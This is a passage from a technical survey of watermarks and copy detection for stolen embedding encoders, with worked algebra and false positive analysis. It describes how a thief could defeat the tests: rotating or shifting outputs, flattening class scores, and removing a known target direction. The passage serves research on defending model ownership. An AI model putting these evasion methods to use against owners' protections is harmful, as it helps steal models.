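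Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner stores the target vector $e_t$ and compares the suspect's outputs with it. If the copy computes $e_i$ and the thief returns $Re_i$, the owner measures

$$\cos(Re_i,e_t)=\frac{e_i^{\top}R^{\top}e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|}=\cos(e_i,\,R^{\top}e_t)$$

Testing a copy rotated by $R$ for the original target $e_t$ is the same as testing the unrotated copy for the wrong target, $R^{\top}e_t$. In 1,536 dimensions, a random rotation almost always makes the wrong target nearly perpendicular to the real one, so the stored vector no longer matches the watermark in the rotated copy.

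Peng and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2023. The owner chooses a target text and uses the victim's embedding of it as $e_t$ when marking. At test time, the owner sends that text to the suspect and uses whatever comes back as the target. If the copy's own embedding of the text is $\hat e_t$, the thief returns $R\hat e_t$, and

$$\cos(Re_i,R\hat e_t)=\frac{e_i^{\top}R^{\top}R\,\hat e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|\hat e_t\|}=\cos(e_i,\hat e_t)$$

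because $R^{\top}R=I$. The owner never needs to know $R$. Yang and colleagues re-sent the target text for WARDEN, ESpeW and RegionMarker, which is why all three survived the shift.

Using the vectors from the earlier example, let $(3,4,0)$ be the target, $(0,4,3)$ the embedding of a trigger text and $(4,0,3)$ that of an ordinary text. Their cosines with the target are 0.64 and 0.48, a difference of 0.16. The thief then moves the last coordinate of each embedding to the front, which gives $(3,0,4)$ and $(3,4,0)$. Their cosines with the stored target are 0.36 and 1, so the difference is −0.64, which has the wrong sign. Replacing the stored target with the suspect's own embedding of the target text, $(0,3,4)$, restores the cosines to 0.64 and 0.48.

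Zhang and colleagues illustrate their proof with a 180-degree rotation that turns every embedding $e$ into $-e$. Every cosine changes sign, so $\Delta_{\cos}$ becomes negative, and they conclude that verification fails. But reversing both distributions leaves the largest gap between them unchanged, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value would still indicate theft, even with a stored target. Their conclusion is much more plausible for a random rotation.

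Re-sending the target weakens the signal because the copy reproduces the target text's embedding only approximately. For EmbMarker, $\Delta_{\cos}$ fell from 0.041 to 0.025 on SST2 and from 0.129 to 0.086 on AG News. RegionMarker's apparent drop from 0.119 to 0.028 after a shift also seems to come from re-sending the target, not from the shift. The tests on unaltered copies evidently used the stored target, and by the algebra above, an unaltered copy tested with a re-sent target should score about the same as a shifted one.

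### Scaling, translation and uneven stretches

Uniform scaling does not affect any test based on cosines, whether the owner stores the target or re-sends it. Zhang and colleagues argue that scaling breaks WET because multiplying the outputs by $\alpha$ moves the decoded embedding a distance of $|\alpha-1|\,\|e_o\|$ from the original, but WET's test uses the cosine, which scaling does not change.

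Translation does change cosines, even with a re-sent target. Suppose that $e_i$ and $\hat e_t$ have length 1 and that the thief adds a constant vector $d$ of length $L$, perpendicular to both. Then

$$\cos(e_i+d,\,\hat e_t+d)=\frac{\cos(e_i,\hat e_t)+L^2}{1+L^2}$$

Adding a constant vector of length $L$ to every embedding moves all the cosines towards 1 and shrinks $\Delta_{\cos}$ by a factor of $1+L^2$. A constant of length 5 would reduce EmbMarker's 0.025 to 0.001, so an owner who relied on a minimum value of $\Delta_{\cos}$ would miss the copy. However, the order of the cosines stays the same, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends only on their order. A random constant in 1,536 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most embeddings, so the p-value should barely change.

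Centring the suspect's outputs cancels the constant exactly, as before. Another method follows from Zhang and colleagues' equations, which show that translation, rotation and uniform scaling do not change the angle between two embeddings measured from the embedding of a third text. An owner who sends the target text and one reference text could therefore make the test immune to POSTER's full combination of alterations. The mark might be weaker when measured this way, and the published results for EmbMarker and RegionMarker do not cover it.

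Uneven stretches are harder to handle because, for a general matrix $A$, the inner product becomes $e_i^{\top}A^{\top}A\,\hat e_t$, and $A^{\top}A$ does not cancel. Yang and colleagues' test with a random projection is fairly mild, since a large random matrix roughly preserves angles. With 1,536 output coordinates, the typical error in a cosine is at most about 0.026. Tanh hardly changes unit-length text embeddings, as explained earlier. Yang and colleagues did not test a severely uneven stretch.

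### Marks that have no target text

WET cannot use a re-sent target because its key is the owner's stored matrix. After a rotation, decoding gives $T^{-1}RTe_o$, which generally does not resemble $e_o$. But the two failures in the table are easier to repair than they look. WET's square matrix has the same pattern in every row, moved along by one place each time, so the result is the same whether the shift comes before or after the matrix. If $S$ is the shift,

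$$T^{-1}STe_o=Se_o$$

The decoded embedding is the original shifted by 100 places. The owner could try all 1,536 possible shifts and look for one that gives a cosine near 0.9 with the original. If the thief drops coordinates but keeps the rest in order, the owner can delete the matching rows of $T$ and decode with the pseudoinverse of the remaining rows. If two thirds of the rows remain, the decoded embedding should have a cosine of about 0.8 with the original.

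Neither repair works for a random shuffle, because there are too many possible shuffles to try. The owner would first have to estimate the shuffle from paired outputs, as in the alignment methods. A close match after alignment would be evidence of copying even without a watermark.

A rotation also invalidates SemMark's comparison, which is between the suspect's embedding and $M(e_o)$, a vector the owner computes. The owner cannot fix this by re-sending a target text, because $M(e_o)$ is a network's output and need not be the embedding of any text. The fitted matrix that Li and colleagues use for shortened embeddings could in principle undo a rotation too, but it would need the same check that the fit does not itself introduce the watermark.

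Zhang and colleagues extend their argument to SAW, a watermark that hides a string of bits in each embedding for a fixed decoder to read. They expect each decoded bit to be right only about half the time after a random rotation. SAW's decoder, like WET's matrix, depends on the coordinates keeping the meanings they had when the owner set it up.

### What a test reveals to the thief

Re-sending the target works only if the thief applies the same alteration to the output of every query in the test, so the owner should send all the queries from one account and finish before the thief is likely to change the alteration.

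Running the test also reveals the target text to the suspect's operator. Shetty, Teng and colleagues showed that a thief who knows EmbMarker's target can remove the mark completely. With the target embedding's direction removed, the p-value exceeded 0.83 on SST2 and 0.17 on every other dataset. A thief who logged queries might notice one normal sentence among dozens of four-word lists, buy its embedding from the victim and remove that direction from the copy's outputs. The lists would also reveal the trigger words.

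An owner can hide the target text among many ordinary sentences. WARDEN has separate targets, so the owner can also use one per test and keep the others secret. RegionMarker and SemMark can test with only normal sentences, which makes their queries less conspicuous.

### False positives

WARDEN and RegionMarker both declare theft if any one of their p-values is low enough. For an encoder without the watermark, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent tests gives a p-value below $\alpha$ is

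$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

Testing RegionMarker's three regions at its threshold of 0.05 gives a 14.3% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Testing ten WARDEN targets at 0.05 would give 40%. The tests share their unmarked texts, so they are not fully independent and the true figures may be somewhat lower. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

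The corrected threshold for RegionMarker is 0.017. Its results for shifted and shortened SST2 copies still pass. Two other results might not, because Yang and colleagues report their p-values only as below 0.05 (SST2 after clustering-based removal) and below 0.02 (the shortened copy on Enron Spam).

Shetty, Teng and colleagues acknowledge that WARDEN can produce false positives when it has many targets, and suggest checking $\Delta_{\cos}$ as well. But WARDEN's reported $\Delta_{\cos}$ is the largest among all its targets, so this check is also biased toward false positives.

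Even with a correction for multiple tests, this test could produce false positives. Trigger texts and ordinary texts contain different words, so any encoder may place them at slightly different distances from the target. Like the t-test in dataset inference, this test responds to any difference, whatever its cause. Shetty, Xu and Lau's results suggest that this matters. When they ran the paraphrasing attack on a victim with no watermark, the test still separated trigger texts from other texts with an AUC of up to 88.5% on AG News.

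Small samples partly conceal this, because slight differences look significant only in large samples. Many of the p-values for unmarked or cleaned copies in the EmbMarker and WARDEN papers, such as 0.03, 0.08, 0.57 and 0.83, are values that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives when comparing two sets of 20 texts. The problem may remain even with 20 texts. Peng and colleagues report p-values of just over 0.03 for unmarked copies on two of their four datasets. These copies would not count as stolen at EmbMarker's threshold of 0.005, but they probably would at RegionMarker's threshold of 0.05.

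RegionMarker is more exposed to this problem because it selects its test texts by meaning. Texts from one region resemble each other, so a good independent encoder could easily place them nearer to a given target text, or farther from it, than other texts. Yang and colleagues report no tests on unmarked encoders, so nobody can tell how much of the measured difference comes from the watermark. EmbMarker's unmarked controls are copies of the same victim, so its false positive rate for independent encoders is also unmeasured.

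An owner who chose the trigger words secretly and at random could calculate the test's false positive rate without assuming anything about how encoders treat different words. The owner would draw 999 more sets in the same way, never use them for marking, and run the test with each. If an encoder never learned the mark, the real set is equivalent to the other 999, so it has only a 0.1% chance of giving the largest difference. An owner using RegionMarker could do the same with the 560 ways of choosing three regions out of 16, provided the original choice was random. This takes many more queries than running the test once.

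## Watermarks trained into the encoder, and copies that return only class scores

The tests described so far all need the suspect's embeddings. A thief can withhold them by training a classifier on top of the copy and selling only its class scores or a single label. This hides far more than shuffling or rotating the embeddings does, but it shrinks the thief's market, since a customer who needs to sort X-rays can't use a classifier for traffic signs.

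### What a classifier hides

Suppose the copy's embeddings have 2,048 coordinates and the classifier has ten classes. The ten scores add up to 1, so the tester gets nine independent numbers per input, and infinitely many embeddings would produce the same nine. The tester therefore cannot use the cosine score, GrOVe, POSTER, the Gaussian-mixture test or the watermarks in returned embeddings as published, because they all require the embedding.

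An owner can't identify a copy by using regression to predict the suspect's scores from the victim's embeddings. The predictions would be good for a copy, but they would also be good for an honest classifier. An accurate honest classifier usually returns the right class, and a linear layer can predict the right class from any good encoder's embeddings.

COPYCOP loses most of its power too. Unchanged scores no longer show that the embedding is unchanged, because it may have moved only in directions the classifier ignores. If the thief returns only labels, nearly every small change leaves the label the same.

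If an encoder gives two inputs the same embedding, every classifier built on it gives them the same scores and label, however the thief alters the embeddings before they reach the classifier. Two images that look nothing alike can therefore identify an encoder if they have the same embedding under it and different embeddings under others.

### Identifying an encoder from labels alone

*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) used such pairs to identify the public model a classifier was built on, given only the classifier's top label. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, developed a similar method that needs only query access to the candidate encoders. For each candidate and each of ten ordinary photographs, they start from five images of random noise and adjust them until the candidate gives them nearly the same embedding as the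 photograph. For each candidate, they then measure how often the service gives an adjusted image the same label as its photograph. They conclude that the service uses a candidate if it is the only one whose match rate exceeds the candidates' average by more than 1.7 standard deviations.

With six candidates, the method identified the encoder behind 16 of 18 image classifiers and named no encoder for the other two. Making the images took about a million queries per candidate, at an estimated cost of $100, but an owner could make them from the victim encoder for free. The suspect receives only 60 queries per candidate.

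Some of these identifications rest on very little evidence. In one case, only one of 50 noise images matched for the right candidate and none matched for the others, yet this gave the highest possible score. With $N$ candidates that maximum is $(N-1)/\sqrt N$, which is 2.04 for six candidates. For four it is 1.5, which is too low for the test to identify any of them.

The same weakness produces false accusations. When Fu and colleagues removed the true encoder from the candidates, the method named another encoder in one of six cases. The published scores show that one matching image out of 50 decided that case. Applying the same rule to their scores for the other 12 classifiers gives one more false accusation, for a total of two in 18.

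All these services used the public encoder itself. A copy trained on photographs probably won't reproduce the victim's behaviour on adjusted noise, so the method may not detect copies. The method also shows only that two models have a common origin. Anyone with access to the encoder can make such images, including the thief, who could use them to accuse the owner. Watermarks address this second problem because the owner adds them before the theft.

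### SSLGuard and its secret vector

The first watermark for such encoders came from Cong, He and Zhang (2022), in *SSLGuard*. It works only when the tester can see embeddings. The owner picks a secret vector $v$ with 256 coordinates and a trigger, a patch of pixels that covers 35% of an image. The owner then fine-tunes the encoder $f$ together with a small network $G$, the decoder, so that $G(f(x))$ points along $v$ for images with the trigger and not for other images. To test a suspect, the owner sends it 100 images with the trigger and computes the watermark rate:

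$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{sim}(G(f(x_i)),v)>0.5\big]$$

The verdict is theft if more than half of the images pass. Two random vectors with 256 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in absolute value, so a cosine threshold of 0.5 is demanding.

Extraction would normally remove this watermark, because the thief's queries don't contain the trigger. Cong and colleagues therefore simulate the theft during training. A "shadow" encoder learns to imitate the watermarked one, and the owner adjusts the trigger and the decoder until they work on both. Copies made by a simulated thief had watermark rates between 0.90 and 1.00. Without the shadow encoder, the rate was 0.00 for copies of all three victim encoders.

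The simulated thefts closely resembled the way the shadow encoder was trained. One used the same query images, architecture and loss. The others changed either the architecture or the images, but the new images came from the same collection. Copies trained with mean squared error or InfoNCE, or on a different kind of photograph, remain untested.

The researchers also tried adding noise to the inputs and outputs, rounding, pruning, and overwriting with a second watermark. The mark survived nearly all of these while the encoder remained useful. The worst result was a rate of exactly 0.50 after 40% pruning, which counts as a miss under their rule. Their fine-tuning test was mild because they retrained the pruned encoder to match the watermarked one, which could restore the mark.

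They did not test shuffling, padding or rotation. A shuffle would probably defeat SSLGuard, because the decoder was trained with each coordinate in its original place, and its output for shuffled embeddings would not be expected to point along the secret vector. Using 100 images would not help much. Jiang and colleagues found that embeddings of images with the trigger have cosine similarities of 0.99 with one another, so the images would tend to pass or fail together.

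The evidence on innocent encoders is limited. The three clean encoders all had a rate of 0.00, but the decoder was trained partly to reject those same encoders. Applying each victim's key to the other two watermarked encoders was a better check, and all six combinations gave 0.00.

### A private rotation task

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a watermark without a trigger in their 2022 paper on extraction. The owner picks an image change, such as rotation, that contrastive training doesn't teach the encoder to ignore, and trains the encoder to preserve information about it. For rotation, each training image appears once rotated by 0 to 180 degrees and once by 180 to 360. A small network, the predictor, learns to tell from the embedding which range was used.

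A copy inherits this information because it also affects the embeddings of ordinary images. An independent encoder's embeddings should give the predictor an accuracy of about 50%. For copies of a CIFAR10 encoder, the reported difference from that baseline was 0.07 after 10,000 queries and 0.11 after 50,000. For copies of an SVHN encoder, the differences were 0.06 and 0.09. All four p-values were below $10^{-10}$.

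The researchers acknowledge two strong assumptions: that honest encoders don't carry the same information, and that the thief can't guess the task and remove it. Rotation may not satisfy the first, since predicting rotation is a known way to train encoders. An honest encoder trained that way would probably still be judged innocent, because the owner's predictor is fitted to the victim encoder's coordinates.

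For the same reason, the predictor would probably miss a shuffled copy. The owner could retrain it on the suspect's outputs so that the order of coordinates no longer mattered, but then any encoder that preserved information about rotation would appear stolen. Retraining SSLGuard's decoder would be even worse, because almost any encoder can recognise a patch that covers a third of the image, and a new decoder could learn to map the encoder's response to the secret vector.

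The rotation mark is also easy to remove from a stolen weight file. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the mark's p-value from $1.67\times10^{-25}$ to 1.00, and heavy pruning had the same effect. They say 1,000 images are enough for the fine-tuning. The mark lowered the encoder's accuracy by 14.9 points.

### SSL-WM: many inputs, one label

Lv, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SSL-WM*, designed a watermark that can be detected from a classifier's outputs. They add a small trigger to images of many kinds and train the encoder to give all of these images similar embeddings. Any classifier the thief later adds receives nearly the same embedding for every image with the trigger, so it tends to give them all the same label. The owner doesn't need to know the thief's task or which label this will be.

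The test measures how varied the labels are, using Shannon entropy. If a share $y_k$ of the answers falls in class $k$, then

$$H=-\sum_k y_k\log_2 y_k$$

Answers spread evenly over ten classes have an entropy of 3.32 bits, and answers all in one class have an entropy of 0. The owner computes $H$ for several batches of ordinary images and for one batch with the trigger, $H_{\mathrm{wm}}$, and combines them in an outlier index:

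$$\frac{\mathrm{median}(H)-H_{\mathrm{wm}}}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the entropies from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. An index above 3 counts as theft.

Across 22 combinations of encoder and task, some involving text, the index for watermarked encoders ranged from 3.67 to 99.45. It stayed high when the thief fine-tuned every layer for a new task. Because the test uses only labels, noise added to the scores changed few answers until there was enough to ruin the classifier's accuracy. Even then, the index stayed above 7.

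The threshold of 3 is based on the assumption that an innocent model's index follows a normal distribution, which would put it above 3 or below −3 only 0.3% of the time. Two of the 22 clean models fell outside that range, with indices of −3.92 and −3.59. Neither would count as stolen, because both indices are negative. But when Jiang and colleagues repeated the set-up, clean models had indices from 1.72 to 4.53, so at least one would have counted as stolen. A threshold of 5 would clear all of these clean models but miss three of the 22 watermarked ones.

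Lv and colleagues also ran their test on encoders with SSLGuard's watermark:

| Task | SSL-WM | SSLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 88.95 | −0.675 |
| CINIC-10 | 47.06 | −0.674 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 68.01 | 0.305 |
| STL10 | 50.17 | 3.512 |

SSLGuard fails on three of the four tasks. However, it was not designed for this test, and the trigger covered only 1.56% of the image, while the triggers in the SSLGuard paper all covered at least 5%.

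### ArmSSL: comparing an image with its marked twin

Pulling all the marked embeddings together leaves a tight cluster that a thief can find. Jiang and colleagues avoid the cluster in *ArmSSL* (2026). The owner picks a group of similar training images and makes a twin of each by adding a trigger. Training then makes the embeddings of an image and its twin orthogonal, by minimising

$$\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\big|\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i),f(x_i'))\big|$$

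where $x_i'$ is the twin of $x_i$ and $S$ is the number of pairs. Other terms scatter the twins among the embeddings of ordinary images from other groups and keep the encoder's behaviour on normal images close to the original.

If embeddings are visible, the owner checks whether the cosine within each pair is far below 1, since the trigger should barely change the embeddings of an encoder without the mark. If only scores are visible, the owner checks whether the trigger shifts the classifier's confidence by more than a margin of 0.15, or 0.2 for encoders trained on ImageNet. The margin is an improvement on the earlier tests that respond to any difference.

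These are the p-values for a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10. The last column uses a CIFAR10 classifier built on the stolen encoder.

| Model tested | Embeddings visible | Scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stolen, unchanged | $2.98\times10^{-58}$ | $3.43\times10^{-26}$ |
| Stolen, fine-tuned | $1.50\times10^{-15}$ | $4.21\times10^{-23}$ |
| Stolen, 60% pruned | $4.77\times10^{-42}$ | $5.10\times10^{-18}$ |
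| Stolen, 85% pruned | 1.00 | $3.46\times10^{-12}$ |

The test missed one stolen encoder, whose accuracy had fallen to 41%. It flagged none of the 64 independent encoders, some of which were trained with the victim's data and settings. That result is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 4.6%.

ArmSSL compares its watermark with SSLGuard and SSL-WM on secrecy. A detector called DECREE, which tries to reconstruct hidden triggers, found the watermark in all 64 encoders marked with SSLGuard and all 64 marked with SSL-WM, but in only 8 of 64 marked with ArmSSL. DECREE also raised one or two false alarms among 64 clean encoders. The paper doesn't compare how well the three watermarks can be verified, so their p-values, outlier indices and watermark rates don't show which is easiest to verify.

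### Altered outputs and flattened scores

ArmSSL compares two outputs from the same suspect encoder, so the owner doesn't have to match the suspect's coordinates to the victim's. Shuffling, padding and rotation preserve the cosine similarity between the two outputs, so they don't affect the test.

Adding a constant does affect the cosine. Suppose an image has the embedding $(3,4,0)$ and its twin has $(0,0,5)$, with a cosine of 0. If the thief adds 10 to every coordinate, the cosine rises to 0.94 and the pair looks almost unmarked. Centring fixed this problem elsewhere, but it can make things worse here. If the suspect's average embedding lies halfway between the two, centring makes them exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. ArmSSL's test uses the absolute value, so it would treat the pair as a perfect match. A safer measure is the distance between the twins divided by the typical distance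 between unrelated images, because rotation, scaling and translation don't change this ratio. Jiang and colleagues tested none of these alterations.

Behind a classifier, an affine alteration gains the thief nothing, because the classifier's weights can absorb it. The thief can alter the scores instead. With $K$ classes, replacing each score $s_k$ with

$$s_k'=\frac{0.95}{K}+0.05\,s_k$$

keeps every label the same but shrinks every shift in confidence to a twentieth of its size, well below ArmSSL's margin. The owner could respond by measuring how much the scores vary over ordinary images and rescaling them. A thief who returns only labels would rule out ArmSSL's published test altogether, but not SSL-WM's.

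### Stolen weight files and trained copies

An insider who takes the weight file gets the watermark with it and has to remove it. A thief who trains a copy on purchased outputs gets only what those outputs reveal. Most of the evidence for the two watermarks that work through a classifier concerns the wrong kind of theft for a seller of embeddings:

| Watermark | What the tester must see | Stolen weight file | Copy trained on outputs |
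|---|---|---|---|
| SSLGuard | embeddings | survived pruning and overwriting | survived |
| Rotation task | embeddings | lost after fine-tuning or heavy pruning | survived |
| SSL-WM | labels | survived fine-tuning and moderate pruning | not tested |
| ArmSSL | embeddings or scores | survived fine-tuning and moderate pruning | not tested |

Lv and colleagues leave extraction to future work, but SSLGuard's rate of 0.00 without a shadow encoder suggests that their watermark would not survive extraction. None of the methods in these papers detects a trained copy behind a classifier.

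Adding a shadow encoder to SSL-WM or ArmSSL, an obvious experiment, would conflict with a safeguard against forgery. A thief can search a stolen encoder for a pattern that behaves like a trigger and then claim to be the owner. Against one earlier watermark, such a forged pattern worked 92% of the time, compared with 89% for the genuine one. Lv and colleagues therefore suggest computing the trigger from a cryptographic hash of the owner's name and a secret key. SSLGuard's trigger works on copies because training shaped it to do so, which is impossible when a hash determines the trigger. An owner who wanted both protections could instead deposit the finished trigger with a notary before selling any embeddings.

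## Telling a copy from an independently trained encoder

A detection test must catch copies without flagging independently trained encoders. These aims conflict because each alteration the tester tries to undo adds another way to make an unrelated encoder look like the victim encoder.

### The cost of allowing for more alterations

Suppose a tester allows for a set $G$ of maps. They look for the map in $G$ that brings the suspect's embeddings $s_i$ closest to the victim's embeddings $v_i$, then measure the distance that remains:

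$$D_G=\min_{g\in G}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|g(s_i)-v_i\|^2$$

Adding maps to $G$ can lower $D_G$ but never raise it. If $G$ already contains the map that undoes the thief's alteration, a copy's $D_G$ is close to the copying error, so more maps can lower it only slightly. An independent encoder's $D_G$ can fall much further. The table shows roughly how far it falls with 5,000 inputs and 1,536 coordinates when the two sets of embeddings are as unrelated as random unit vectors.

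| Maps the tester allows | Remaining distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Rotations | 1.1 |
| Rotations and uniform scaling | 0.80 |
| All linear maps | 0.69 |
| All continuous invertible maps | 0 |

The last row is the extreme case. In two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can carry any finite set of distinct points onto any other set of the same size. A tester who allowed all such maps could therefore match almost any two encoders, and using more inputs would not help. The tester has to limit how sharply the map can bend. The definition of a copy does this by bounding how much $\phi$ stretches distances.

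With the smaller sets of maps, measuring the distance on new inputs removes this accidental agreement. But independently trained encoders are more alike than random vectors because they learn from similar data, and that resemblance remains on new inputs.

### How alike independent encoders become

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when their training data and objectives differ. The researchers compared 78 image models by measuring how often two models gave an image the same nearest neighbours. Models that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. The researchers suggest that few representations suit many tasks at once, and that larger models are better at finding them.

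They also give a theoretical argument, for an idealised contrastive encoder $f$ that learns which observations occur together. With enough data, its inner products satisfy

$$f(a)^{\top}f(b)=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}+c$$

where $P(a\mid b)$ is the probability of observing $a$ near $b$ and $c$ is a constant. Apart from $c$, the right-hand side depends only on the data. Centring removes the constant, and two sets of vectors with the same inner products differ only by a rotation. In this ideal case, POSTER's alignment would leave no distance between two honest encoders, and their CKA would be 1.

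Real models are far from this ideal. The highest agreement Huh and colleagues found between image and language models was 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours on average. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and perfect agreement is noise or real disagreement.

Later work has disputed how much even this shows. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the similarity scores of 204 pairs of image and language models for the similarity expected by chance, which grows with the number of coordinates and layers compared. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances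 between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers. When the layer was fixed in advance, larger language models still had higher corrected scores, so distances may be converging after all. A tester with a customer account sees only the final embedding, so has no layers to choose from.

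*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still agree on nearest neighbours when the collection being searched is larger. An image model and a language model agreed on 13.5% of the ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 image–caption pairs, but on 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. This is strong evidence against close agreement between images and text. However, a detection test compares two image encoders or two text encoders, and the paper found that agreement within such pairs stayed stable as the collection grew.

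Shared neighbours are therefore poor evidence of copying. This helps explain why some independent encoders had a mutual information score of 0.90, since that score depends on nearest neighbours.

### When training fixes an encoder up to a linear map

Shi and colleagues also ask how similar two separate training runs should be. They first study a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. Like a customer's linear classifier, the second matrix can undo any invertible linear map applied to the embeddings, so the data alone determine the embeddings only up to such a map.

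The training procedure determines the remaining differences between independently trained encoders. Under idealised gradient descent, the starting weights decide how much the map stretches each direction, and more data doesn't remove this difference between runs. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, does remove it. The best solutions for a given dataset then all have the same distances between embeddings and differ only by a rotation.

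For an idealised contrastive encoder, the training objective matters most. Two encoders trained with the same objective approach the same distances as their data grow. An encoder trained with InfoNCE and one trained with a different contrastive loss approach distances related by

$$D_B=2\left(1-e^{-D_A/(2t)}\right)$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are squared distances and $t$ is the InfoNCE temperature. This curve always rises, so the two encoders agree on the order of all distances but not on their sizes. Changing only the InfoNCE temperature rescales every distance by the same factor, which a test that allows for uniform scaling would ignore.

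If real encoders behaved like this, the innocent encoder most likely to fail a test would be one that a rival trained with the victim's objective on similar data. Real encoders may not behave this way, because Shi and colleagues' experiments on trained networks that don't meet the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of the predictions.

### Translating between text encoders

Independently trained text encoders are similar enough that their embeddings can be translated without matched examples. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to convert one encoder's embeddings into another's, with each encoder embedding a separate set of a million passages. Training pushed the converted embeddings to statistically resemble the target encoder's, return to their original values when converted back, and preserve the similarities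 between texts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), does this with linear maps.

Jha and colleagues then tested whether each converted embedding was closer to the target encoder's embedding of the same text than to its embeddings of 8,191 other texts. Across 20 pairings of five encoders, this was true for 82% to 100% of texts. The average cosine similarity between a converted embedding and the correct one was 0.74 to 0.92.

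The cosines are weaker evidence than the matching. Translations from GTR to the encoder E5 had an average cosine of 0.83, but so did those of a baseline method that ranked the right text 3,888th on average, hardly better than chance. E5 evidently gives all texts fairly similar embeddings, so even a wrong match has a high cosine. On medical records, the same translation had a cosine of 0.82 but found the right record only 1% of the time.

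The results for untranslated embeddings are more worrying for detection. Three of the encoders, GTE, E5 and Stella, are built on BERT, an older public language model. When Jha and colleagues compared these three directly, coordinate by coordinate, the closest embedding belonged to the right text at least 99% of the time, with average cosine similarities of 0.38 to 0.68. For every other pairing, direct comparison almost never found the right text.

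The likely reason is that the three began from the same published weights and training never moved their coordinates far apart, so none of them needs to be a copy of another. Even the simple cosine score, which allows for hardly any alterations, could therefore wrongly flag an encoder as stolen when it only shares a public starting point with the victim.

### Is a copy closer still?

For unit vectors, the cosines of 0.74 to 0.92 for translated text encoders correspond to squared distances of 0.52 to 0.16. In the POSTER tests, aligned copies of OpenAI's text encoder had squared distances of 0.02 to 0.03 from the victim, at most a fifth of the smallest of those distances. The copies of the face encoders were 0.25 to 0.29 from their victims, well inside the range for translated text encoders.

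This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different encoders and data. It probably also overstates the gap for text, because Jha and colleagues' translator was trained without matched embeddings. A tester has thousands of them and could use them to map an independent encoder's outputs closer to the victim's. Neither experiment included the hardest case, an independent encoder trained with the victim's data, objective and starting weights.

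So a good copy is probably closer to its victim than an independently trained encoder is, but a poor copy may not be. A tester might widen the gap by removing what independent encoders have in common. They would predict the victim's embeddings from those of several independent encoders, then check whether the suspect's embeddings help predict the remaining error. A copy's embeddings should help, because the copy also learned the victim's peculiarities.

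However, those peculiarities may be faint. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different random initializations share the directions in which their embeddings vary most. A victim's distinguishing features may lie mostly in the remaining directions, which a copy learns less accurately because they contribute little to the extraction loss.

### Choosing a control group

No theory predicts how similar an independently trained encoder will be to the original, so the tester has to measure this on controls known to be independent. Gröger and colleagues shuffle one encoder's inputs to find the chance level, which is how similar two encoders would be if they had nothing in common. Almost any two competent encoders are more similar than that, so a tester who used the chance level to set the threshold would mistake nearly every independently trained encoder for a copy.

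A fair control has the same training data, architecture and objective as the victim, and the same starting weights if those are public. It differs only in the random choices made during training. If an innocent suspect was trained differently, these controls will usually resemble the victim more than the suspect does, which makes a false accusation less likely.

The number of controls limits how rare a false positive can be. Suppose the tester trains $m$ controls and flags a suspect only if it is more similar to the victim than all of them. If an innocent suspect is comparable to the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so

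$$P(\text{false positive})=\frac{1}{m+1}$$

A 5% false-positive rate takes 19 controls and a 1% rate takes 99. Each control requires a full training run, which is practical for a small graph encoder but not for one the size of CLIP. Smaller controls would take less compute, but if similarity grows with scale, as Huh and colleagues report, they would underestimate how similar independently trained encoders of the victim's size are to the victim.

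Even a large control group doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports scores from several tests on independent classifiers and on copies. For dataset inference on CIFAR10, the highest score for an independent classifier was 90.0 and the lowest for a copy was 72.8, so no threshold separates the two groups.

### Screening many encoders

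A false positive rate that seems acceptable for testing one suspect can be too high for screening many. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 encoders, of which 5 are copies, with a test that detects 90% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of independent encoders. On average, the test flags $0.05\times995\approx50$ independent encoders and $0.9\times5=4.5$ copies, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

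The table repeats the calculation for stricter thresholds. It assumes that the test still detects 90% of copies, which is optimistic.

| False positive rate | Controls needed | Innocent encoders flagged | Copies flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 49.8 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 1% | 99 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 82% |

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its error rates are the same and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, retesting the flagged encoders would leave about 2.5 innocent encoders and 4 copies. Two similarity tests would probably make related mistakes, because both could wrongly flag an innocent encoder that shares the victim's starting weights.

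Other evidence can matter as much as the test. A positive result multiplies the odds that the suspect is a copy by $0.9/0.05=18$. In the search, the odds start at 5 to 995. If the owner's records show that the suspect's maker bought 250,000 embeddings, the odds might start at 1 to 1, and a positive result would raise them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

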